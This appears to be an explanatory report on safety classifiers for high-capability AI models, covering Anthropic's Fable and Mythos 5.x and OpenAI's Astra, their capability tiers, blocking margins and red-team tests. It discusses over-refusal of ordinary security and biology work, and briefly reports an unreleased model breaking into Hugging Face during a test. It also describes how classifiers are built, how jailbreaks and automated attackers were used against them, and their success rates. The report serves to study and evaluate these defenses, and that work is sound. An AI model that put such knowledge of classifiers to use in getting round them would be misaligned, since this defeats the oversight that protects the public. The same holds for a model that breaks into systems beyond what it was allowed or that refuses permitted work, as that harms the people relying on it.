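# Safety classifiers for high-capability AI models: are they strong enough, and who should decide when to remove them?

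## What do safety classifiers do, and what does it mean to remove one?

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks what people send to a large model and what the model writes back. It stops the exchange when it detects a subject or use that the developer has restricted. Developers combine classifiers with other safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to decline dangerous requests, because none of these measures is reliable alone.

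In 2026 Anthropic also began using classifiers to release one model in two forms. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organizations that defend important software. Both run on the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5 has classifiers that block work in several risky fields, and Anthropic lifted some of those blocks in Mythos 5. In April the company had limited the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners in a program called Project Glasswing, because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for general release. The public got a model of this class less than three months later, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic launched the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and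 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which both share one underlying model and safeguards on Fable make general release possible.

### Dual use and uplift

Much of what people ask of advanced models is dual use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a web browser might have a flaw that lets a malicious page run code on a visitor's computer. An engineer at the browser company wants to find the flaw to repair it, while a criminal wants to find it to break in. Until one of them finds it, they are doing the same work and could send a model the same request word for word. Their work differs only afterward, when the engineer writes a patch and the criminal writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

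Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and a request to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful. "Clearly" is a little too strong, because security professionals test exploits to see whether a flaw is real and break into their clients' systems with permission. Anthropic lists both as work for which a blocked customer may need an exemption.

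The same difficulty is sharper in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, which could equally be a step toward a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this example and adds the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. The company also warns that sophisticated actors know how to exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A classifier has little information beyond the conversation. The user's employer, training and purpose appear there only if the user states them, and anyone can make the same claims.

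Developers worry about uplift, which is the help a model gives a malicious user beyond what that user could get from other available tools, such as a search engine or a weaker model. An answer about a dangerous subject provides no uplift if it only repeats standard textbook material. Uplift shrinks as the alternatives improve, so an answer that provided a good deal of it last year may provide hardly any now.

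### From request to answer

Suppose someone using Fable 5 asks for help with networking code. While the model processes the request, a probe screens it by reading the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it handles text. The probe runs on all traffic. If it finds nothing suspicious, the answer goes out and the user never notices the check. If it flags the exchange, a second classifier, a language model trained for the purpose, checks it too, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the two models, sets out this design for cybersecurity.

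Using two stages saves compute, because a careful classifier takes a lot of it to run and most requests plainly do not need one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on this family of methods, reports an experiment with a first-stage classifier about a third the size of the second. All traffic went through the smaller classifier, and only about 10% went on to the larger, more accurate one. A probe should take even less compute, since it reuses numbers that the main model has to calculate anyway.

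Classifiers learn from examples to separate restricted content from allowed content. The approach goes back to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), named for the "constitution", a written set of rules that defines the two categories. For biology, Anthropic's staff revise the rules, generate new training data from them and retrain the classifier. For cybersecurity, they collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the evasion techniques that concerned them most, and added attacks produced by automated attackers. They weighted the data toward long agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps by itself, because they saw those tasks as the route to large-scale abuse.

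According to Anthropic's customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a stray document can trigger a block. They also cover the model's output, so a block can come in the middle of an answer or deep into a task. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

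What happens after a block depends on the product. Anthropic's apps usually send the blocked request to a less capable model as a fallback, show a notice, and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger the same classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal by default, with a code for the category of the block, and must set up any fallback themselves. The weaker model has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

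At launch, Fable 5's fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and the newer Opus 5 for biology. Falling back makes sense only if the second model is much weaker in the relevant field, as Opus 4.8 is in cybersecurity. ExploitBench divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 measurable steps. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed 10.75 steps on average, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so Anthropic reasons that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 in that field and gives an attacker no uplift over a model that was already on sale. This argument holds as long as the classifiers fire, but those capability tests did not include any attempts to evade them.

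Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the classifiers cover distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's outputs, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with those model-building tasks without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. A hidden safeguard leaves honest users with a worse answer and no way of knowing why, although attackers can use a visible one to learn what is blocked.

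### Errors and jailbreaks

A harmless request that a classifier blocks is a false positive, and a harmful request that it lets through is a false negative. A developer can make a given classifier block requests more or less readily, but this usually reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, so reducing both takes a better classifier.

Anthropic chose to accept many false positives because a false positive means the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, while a false negative could lead to a cyberattack or worse. It therefore set the classifiers to fire even on some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. At launch, it said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback, but that average includes people such as contract drafters, who might never trigger a classifier. Security researchers ran into blocks immediately.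 SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complaining that the model refused innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. It also cited security veteran Matt Suiche, who found that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards.

The boundary has since moved. Fable 5.1, which followed in September, is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still not allowed to develop exploits for them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The engineer and the criminal in the browser example can now both get help finding vulnerabilities.

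Some false negatives are accidental, and others are caused deliberately with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only requests in the safety margin or ambiguous ones, from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behavior, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. A wide safety margin helps here too, because a prompt that gets slightly past the boundary still only reaches requests that were probably harmless. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, so it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly to find. It also supplements the classifiers with other safeguards, including later analysis of stored traffic for patterns of misuse.

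### What removal leaves in place

Most Mythos customers still have some safeguards in place, although people speak of it as the model with its safeguards off. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it gave the Glasswing partners a version with the cybersecurity blocks removed. It planned a separate program for biologists, offering the same model with the biology and chemistry blocks removed but the cybersecurity blocks kept, so a vaccine researcher in that program would get no more help with exploits than a member of the public.

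Removal within a single field is often partial as well. Under the Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams now apply, Anthropic adjusts the safeguards according to an access tier, and its usage policy remains fully in force. The company describes the matching program for life scientists as offering a "more permissive" set of safeguards, which implies that some remain. Monitoring also continues. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' traffic for 30 days, as it does for Fable, so that it can look for misuse afterward. In practice, removing a classifier nearly always means narrowing what it blocks for a particular customer in a particular field.

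Companies can also use the restricted model without joining a verification program. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.2 and is built only to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities. Any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it.

Outside the blocked fields, the public and restricted versions are close to identical. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% on one benchmark of scientific research, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards are triggered. Most users give up very little, but this also means that Fable has all of Mythos's dangerous capabilities behind its classifiers. Etay Maor, who works on threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks, made this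 point to SC Media, calling the protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" that will slow most attackers but are unlikely to stop the patient and well-funded. Classifiers also offer no protection if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Anthropic concedes that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

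Because both products use the same model, the difference in risk between them depends on two decisions. The first is how strict the blocks must be for a model of a given ability, and what evidence is enough to show that they are. The second is who may have them lifted, which could depend on the request, the person making it, or both. Anthropic made both decisions when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said it would consult the US government as it widened access to Mythos.

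## How is the strength of safeguards matched to what a model can do?

Developers try to decide how strict a dangerous model's safeguards must be before that model exists. They publish frameworks that define capability tiers, which are levels of ability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and the safeguards a model needs at each tier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all do this, but their tiers are not equally binding.

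### What puts a model in a tier

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower tier if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic then applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. The higher tier concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. For models in this tier, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong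 as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

The policy has no tier for cyberattacks. The cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5 therefore depend on Anthropic's judgment of each model, even though Mythos Preview's hacking ability made the company consider a broad release too risky.

Anthropic's commitments on safeguards used to be stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the higher biological tier, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably, but it does not promise to achieve that on its own. It argues that if careful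 developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical tier in each field it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model rates High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It rates Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given a high-level goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate.

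OpenAI's models reached both tiers within a year. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

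OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, partly because another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. It held back a larger training run until August 28 and continued smaller work under tighter controls. It also added monitoring, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI then judged the safeguards sufficient. Its *Safety overview* (2026) records that it released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

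In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical tier. Instead, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in mid-August that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. The tier did slow OpenAI down and lead it to add protections. But the company was still working out what safeguards a Critical model needs while preparing one for release, which tiers are meant to prevent.

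Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts more weight on process. Its Critical Capability Levels mark the point where a model could add to expected severe harm, and a lower Tracked Capability Level covers weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. The company runs early warning tests meant to catch a model before it reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, staff build safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree before the company releases the model. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that this process relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Company leaders also make the final decision at Anthropic and OpenAI.

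### Uplift compared with what?

A tier should reflect uplift, so the developer needs a baseline to measure it against. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argued in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that evaluators should consider how much a model adds to the risk from existing technologies such as search engines.

The three frameworks fix that baseline in the past. OpenAI compares the biological help a model gives novices with the help they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its higher biological tier, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps a model from dropping out of its tier just because rival models have become equally dangerous. Without one, every developer could use its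 rivals' models to justify releasing its own, and the total risk could become large even though no single release added much.

What attackers can already get elsewhere still matters when deciding what to block today. If they can download a tool that does the same job as Fable, blocking that job in Fable mainly hurts defenders. Each framework therefore also allows for marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of what is already available. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it assesses the remaining risk. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision at Anthropic, the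 company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report justifying the decision.

These allowances could start a race to the bottom, because a developer that relaxes its safeguards gives its competitors a reason to do the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its own safeguards, but they could still become almost as weak as the rival's.

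### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to individual requests. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it sorts them into four categories by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block all of it |
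| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analyzing malware, managing patches | Allow it, apart from mistaken blocks |

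Even the prohibited category includes work that honest people do. For example, defenders regularly practice evading security software to see whether an intruder could. Anthropic blocks this anyway because it can do great harm and often appears in real attacks. High-risk dual-use work is part of a security professional's daily job, and its legitimacy depends on who does it and who authorized it.

Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, including very complex ones that usually only top experts find. If many available models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable find and fix it too. It does not try to block all flaw-finding because the security community has long held that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly. It does block Fable from writing exploits automatically,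 partly because attackers can build them from public vulnerability reports and patches.

This rule is hard to apply to a real request. When someone asks Fable to check a program for flaws, neither the user nor the classifier can predict what Fable will find. The difficulty of a flaw becomes clear only after the model has found it, and even then the classifier cannot run every rival model on the same code to see whether they would have found it too. A developer that wants to block the difficult cases therefore has to block many easy ones too.

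### Setting the safety margin

How many harmless requests a developer should block depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful, a harmful request that gets through does damage H on average, and blocking a harmless one does damage C. Blocking is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + H). If a missed harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as a needless block, the developer should block everything with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly all the requests just above that threshold will be harmless.

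The fallback model reduces C, which justifies a wider margin. H includes only the damage that the attacker could not have done with other tools, so H falls as other models improve, and the margin should narrow with it. Nobody can measure H well for a rare catastrophe, so the formula is more useful for deciding whether to widen or narrow the margin than for deciding by how much.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin for cybersecurity than its previous models, and went further in biology. It explained in August that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model in June 2026. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

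On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the margin with an updated classifier that had detailed exemptions for benign uses. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable could now help people understand symptoms, interpret lab results and study biology, and it could give health professionals more help with clinical work. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. But the 85% figure counts only fallbacks, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier now misses.

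Working biologists gained much less from the update. Fable still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. This is a considerable loss by the company's own account, because it believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine.

Security staff complained about blocks on ordinary work. SecurityBrief quoted a practitioner who said that terms central to routine defense, such as "CVEs" (catalog entries for known vulnerabilities) and "impact analysis", often triggered the fallback. The practitioner had seen many more mistaken blocks than the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" attributed to Anthropic would imply. That number appears to be Anthropic's launch estimate of the share of sessions with any fallback, which includes correct blocks, so it is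 not a false-positive rate.

Such complaints predate Fable. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Anthropic's coding tool in April about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The tool refused and pointed to an application form for security professionals.

Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity restrictions in September, when Fable 5.1 began to allow users to find software flaws but not to write exploits. Fable 5.2 still had restrictions on cybersecurity and protein design in November, so Anthropic reports Mythos 5.2's scores in those fields instead.

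OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with Astra. In *Path to Astra*, it warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and that they might interrupt long tasks that have no obvious link to cybersecurity. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI considers higher risk.

### Did the models warrant such strict blocks?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This evidence supports strictly blocking exploits more than it supports strictly blocking searches for flaws. Anthropic drew the same distinction three months later in Fable 5.1.

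Anthropic's tests also suggest that the launch margin covered some work where Fable 5 gave little or no uplift. After a reported bypass led to the model's suspension in June, Anthropic found that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the report's demonstration of how to exploit one of them. These tests covered only the flaws in one report, so they do not show what Fable 5 could do with harder ones.

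Later models leave less doubt that AI can find serious software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control. In November OpenAI released the specialized model GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. These results concern OpenAI's models, but they show that by autumn the best AI systems could find and exploit many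 serious flaws, even in software that experts had examined for decades.

The public evidence on biology is weaker. Pannu and colleagues described two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024 in which people playing attackers planned biological attacks. Those with access to a leading language model did not do significantly better than those with only a search engine. In one study, experts who used GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, but not by a statistically significant amount. Pannu and colleagues warned against using such early results to predict what later models could do. They also pointed out that an attacker with a good plan would still need equipment, time and practical skill gained in a laboratory.

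Models have improved enormously since then. In August 2026, Anthropic stated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that its assessments showed the model could significantly help a malicious actor. The announcement did not include the results of those assessments. High scores in protein design confirm that the models are skilled, but they do not show how much further an attacker would get by using them. Randomized trials that give people the same task with or without the model would test that more directly.

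A wide margin in biology can still be reasonable on weaker evidence, because the possible damage is much greater. OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and that society would have few safeguards against it. When the potential harm is that large, even a small chance of real uplift can outweigh many needless blocks. But the margin should not stay where it is indefinitely, since each month of blocked research also does harm.

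### Why the right setting keeps moving

A safeguard can become obsolete even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it just before then, when no other tool could, the model would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift. The same answer would give no uplift today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreak severity follows this logic.

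Open-weight models matter most for this baseline because anyone can run them without the developer's classifiers. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates from general benchmark scores that on December 3 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) is more relevant to cyber safeguards because it measures the gap in cybersecurity alone. That gap is at the short end of the 6 to 12 months within which Anthropic warned that other providers might offer comparable cyber models, potentially without equivalent safeguards, according to the security vendor Contrast Security.

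If Epoch's gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, open-weight models would have reached its level in October or November. They would not match Mythos 5.2 until about May or June 2027. A developer could therefore start to unblock the tasks Mythos Preview could do and keep blocking those that only the newest model can do. It would first need to test open-weight models on the tasks it wants to unblock, because the gap in writing exploits could be longer than the average gap in cybersecurity.

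The same abilities also spread through a developer's own products. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards, scores 67.6% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. It also beats Mythos 5.1 at rediscovering known vulnerabilities and designing proteins. Opus 5.5 is outside the restricted Mythos line, but it has overtaken a model that was available only to vetted organizations, so it needs safeguards of its own. Its abilities may explain why Fable 5.2 still falls back to the much older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

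### What a delay is worth

Critics of gating can point to the short lag. If anyone can download an equally capable model in about half a year, blocks on the public model delay attackers by only that long, but they burden legitimate users for as long as they stay in place.

The usual reply is that defenders can use those months to fix the flaws. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. OpenAI also reported 304 critical Linux findings to the system's maintainers, with proposed patches. Once a user has installed the fix for a flaw, an attacker who later obtains an equally capable model can't use that flaw against them, so a temporary delay can bring lasting protection.

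How much protection the delay brings depends on how fast people install the fixes. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) quotes Jeff Williams, the founder of Contrast Security, as warning that "most organizations still remediate at human speed" while AI finds flaws on an industrial scale. Attackers can also study a patch to work out what it repairs, so organizations that are slow to update may be worse off for a time. The case for the delay is stronger if many defenders benefit during it, and they don't all need direct access to the model to do so. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert.

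A delay is harder to use for building defenses in biology than in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind notes that defenses against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to build, but expects that automated defense could help society adapt to stronger cyberattacks. Governments could use the time to require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, a measure Pannu and colleagues recommend. They consider screening essential but insufficient, because once a dangerous design is public, it could reach people or countries that do not comply with the screening rules.

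## How could anyone show that the classifiers are good enough?

No developer can show that its classifiers have no jailbreaks, because they almost certainly have some. OpenAI shares Anthropic's doubts, and thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning. A developer therefore has to show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, and what an attacker could do with one before the developer noticed.

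### What counts as good enough

Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 so slow and costly that the company can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This suggests that safeguards are adequate if getting past them takes so much effort, and carries such a high risk of detection, that the expected harm from the attackers who still succeed is acceptable. Safeguards can meet this standard despite a known jailbreak if it is narrow or the developer can fix it quickly. If few capable people have looked for jailbreaks, the safeguards can fail the standard even though none is known.

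Detection matters because attackers can try again. Suppose an attacker needs five separate pieces of help from a model, and the safeguards mistakenly allow each request 10% of the time. If the attacker asks for each piece once, the chance of getting all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the attacker can ask for each piece 20 times, the chance of getting a given piece rises to about 88%, and the chance of getting all five is about 52%. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the attacker could keep trying because nobody closed the account.

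The biology safeguards described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rest on similar reasoning. OpenAI expects that a malicious user would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries more about persistent probing than about a single bad answer, and it relies on a combination of refusals, blocks and bans. A universal jailbreak undermines this defense because the technique that gets the first piece of help will probably get the rest. Testers therefore put a lot of work into looking for one.

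Someone also has to decide how much expected harm is acceptable. Apart from the US government's intervention over Fable 5 in June, the companies have decided this themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based partly on an internal report on Astra's safeguards, and company leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary without the details that might help attackers. Anthropic announced in June that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough for general release, but it did not say how many hours a jailbreak should take or how much harm it would tolerate.

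In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher biological tier, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have put it there. Tests of safeguards have the same problem. Unless a developer says beforehand what result would count as a failure, outsiders can't tell whether the test could have stopped the release.

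### Tests with fixed questions

The simplest test is to send the system a prepared set of harmful requests and count how many get through. Anthropic ran this test on Fable 5.1 with examples from every category of cyber activity it wants to block, and the classifiers scored at the top of the scale. Before Fable 5's launch, an outside partner sent that model single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defenses. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Results like these rule out gross failures, but they are less reassuring about a serious attacker, who would try new techniques when the public ones failed.

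OpenAI tested Astra on a harder set of prompts, which other AI models had written to jailbreak OpenAI's earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and 98.2% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 59.0% and 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is biased in Astra's favor because the prompts were selected to beat models like Sol. But half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had learned more than how to recognize familiar attacks. OpenAI ran this test without its production classifiers, so the scores measure only how well the model itself was trained to refuse.

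The smaller GPT-6 models did worse than Astra. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber prompts and 81.3% of the severe biology prompts, while GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts and 73.0% of the severe biology prompts. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones. A test of safeguards needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

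SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, used both kinds of request to test Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%. About one in six of the requests that it should have refused therefore got through, but SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that answers which escape refusal vary a lot in how risky they are.

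### Tests with attackers that adapt

In Anthropic's in-house test, the attacker is another AI model with no safeguards of its own. It can call the protected model up to 400 times. It can tell when the classifiers block it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. It has to achieve a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether it did.

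SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes most of the tasks as simple and unrepresentative of real attacks, and it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised the tasks, ran the test eight times per model, and found the new model about as robust as Fable 5.

The result for Opus 4.8 acts as a control. If the attacker had failed against every model, its low score against Fable 5 might only have meant that the attacker was incompetent. Since the same attacker usually beat Opus 4.8, Fable 5's safeguards must have made a large difference. This is good evidence that Fable 5 is harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, but it doesn't establish that Fable 5 is hard enough to misuse.

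Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran its own automated attacker against Fable 5.1. In 24 scenarios built around code with a known flaw, the attacker never got a working exploit. It did get the model to identify flaws and sometimes to demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic now permits. Gray Swan also tried to extract information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and got something useful for none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones.

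OpenAI reports its automated testing mainly by the amount of computing involved. It used over 700,000 GPU-hours, each equivalent to an hour on one Nvidia A100 chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For Astra, it estimates 200,000 for one part of the work, counting the computing that ran Astra but not the computing that ran the attackers. The figures are hard to compare because the second is a partial count and OpenAI's newer attackers need less computing to do the same job. GPU-hours also measure how much computing the developer used, which may have little to do with how thoroughly it searched. The findings are more informative. The searches turned up new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

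### Tests by people

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report ways to break its system. Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that participants found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks and no universal ones.

Anthropic also hired professional testers for Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

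Trajectory Labs did report 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work, since the model had only found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had combined pieces that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Six of these produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, which would mean that Fable added little. That is plausible for well-known flaws like the ones in this test. But nobody has shown that it holds for flaws too difficult for the weaker model to exploit, which are the ones an attacker would want Fable for.

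OpenAI hired four private organizations to attack Astra's safeguards. It gave them information that ordinary users don't get, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request, so that they could probe likely weak points systematically. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a technique to unlock blocked behavior while leaving the model able to do the work.

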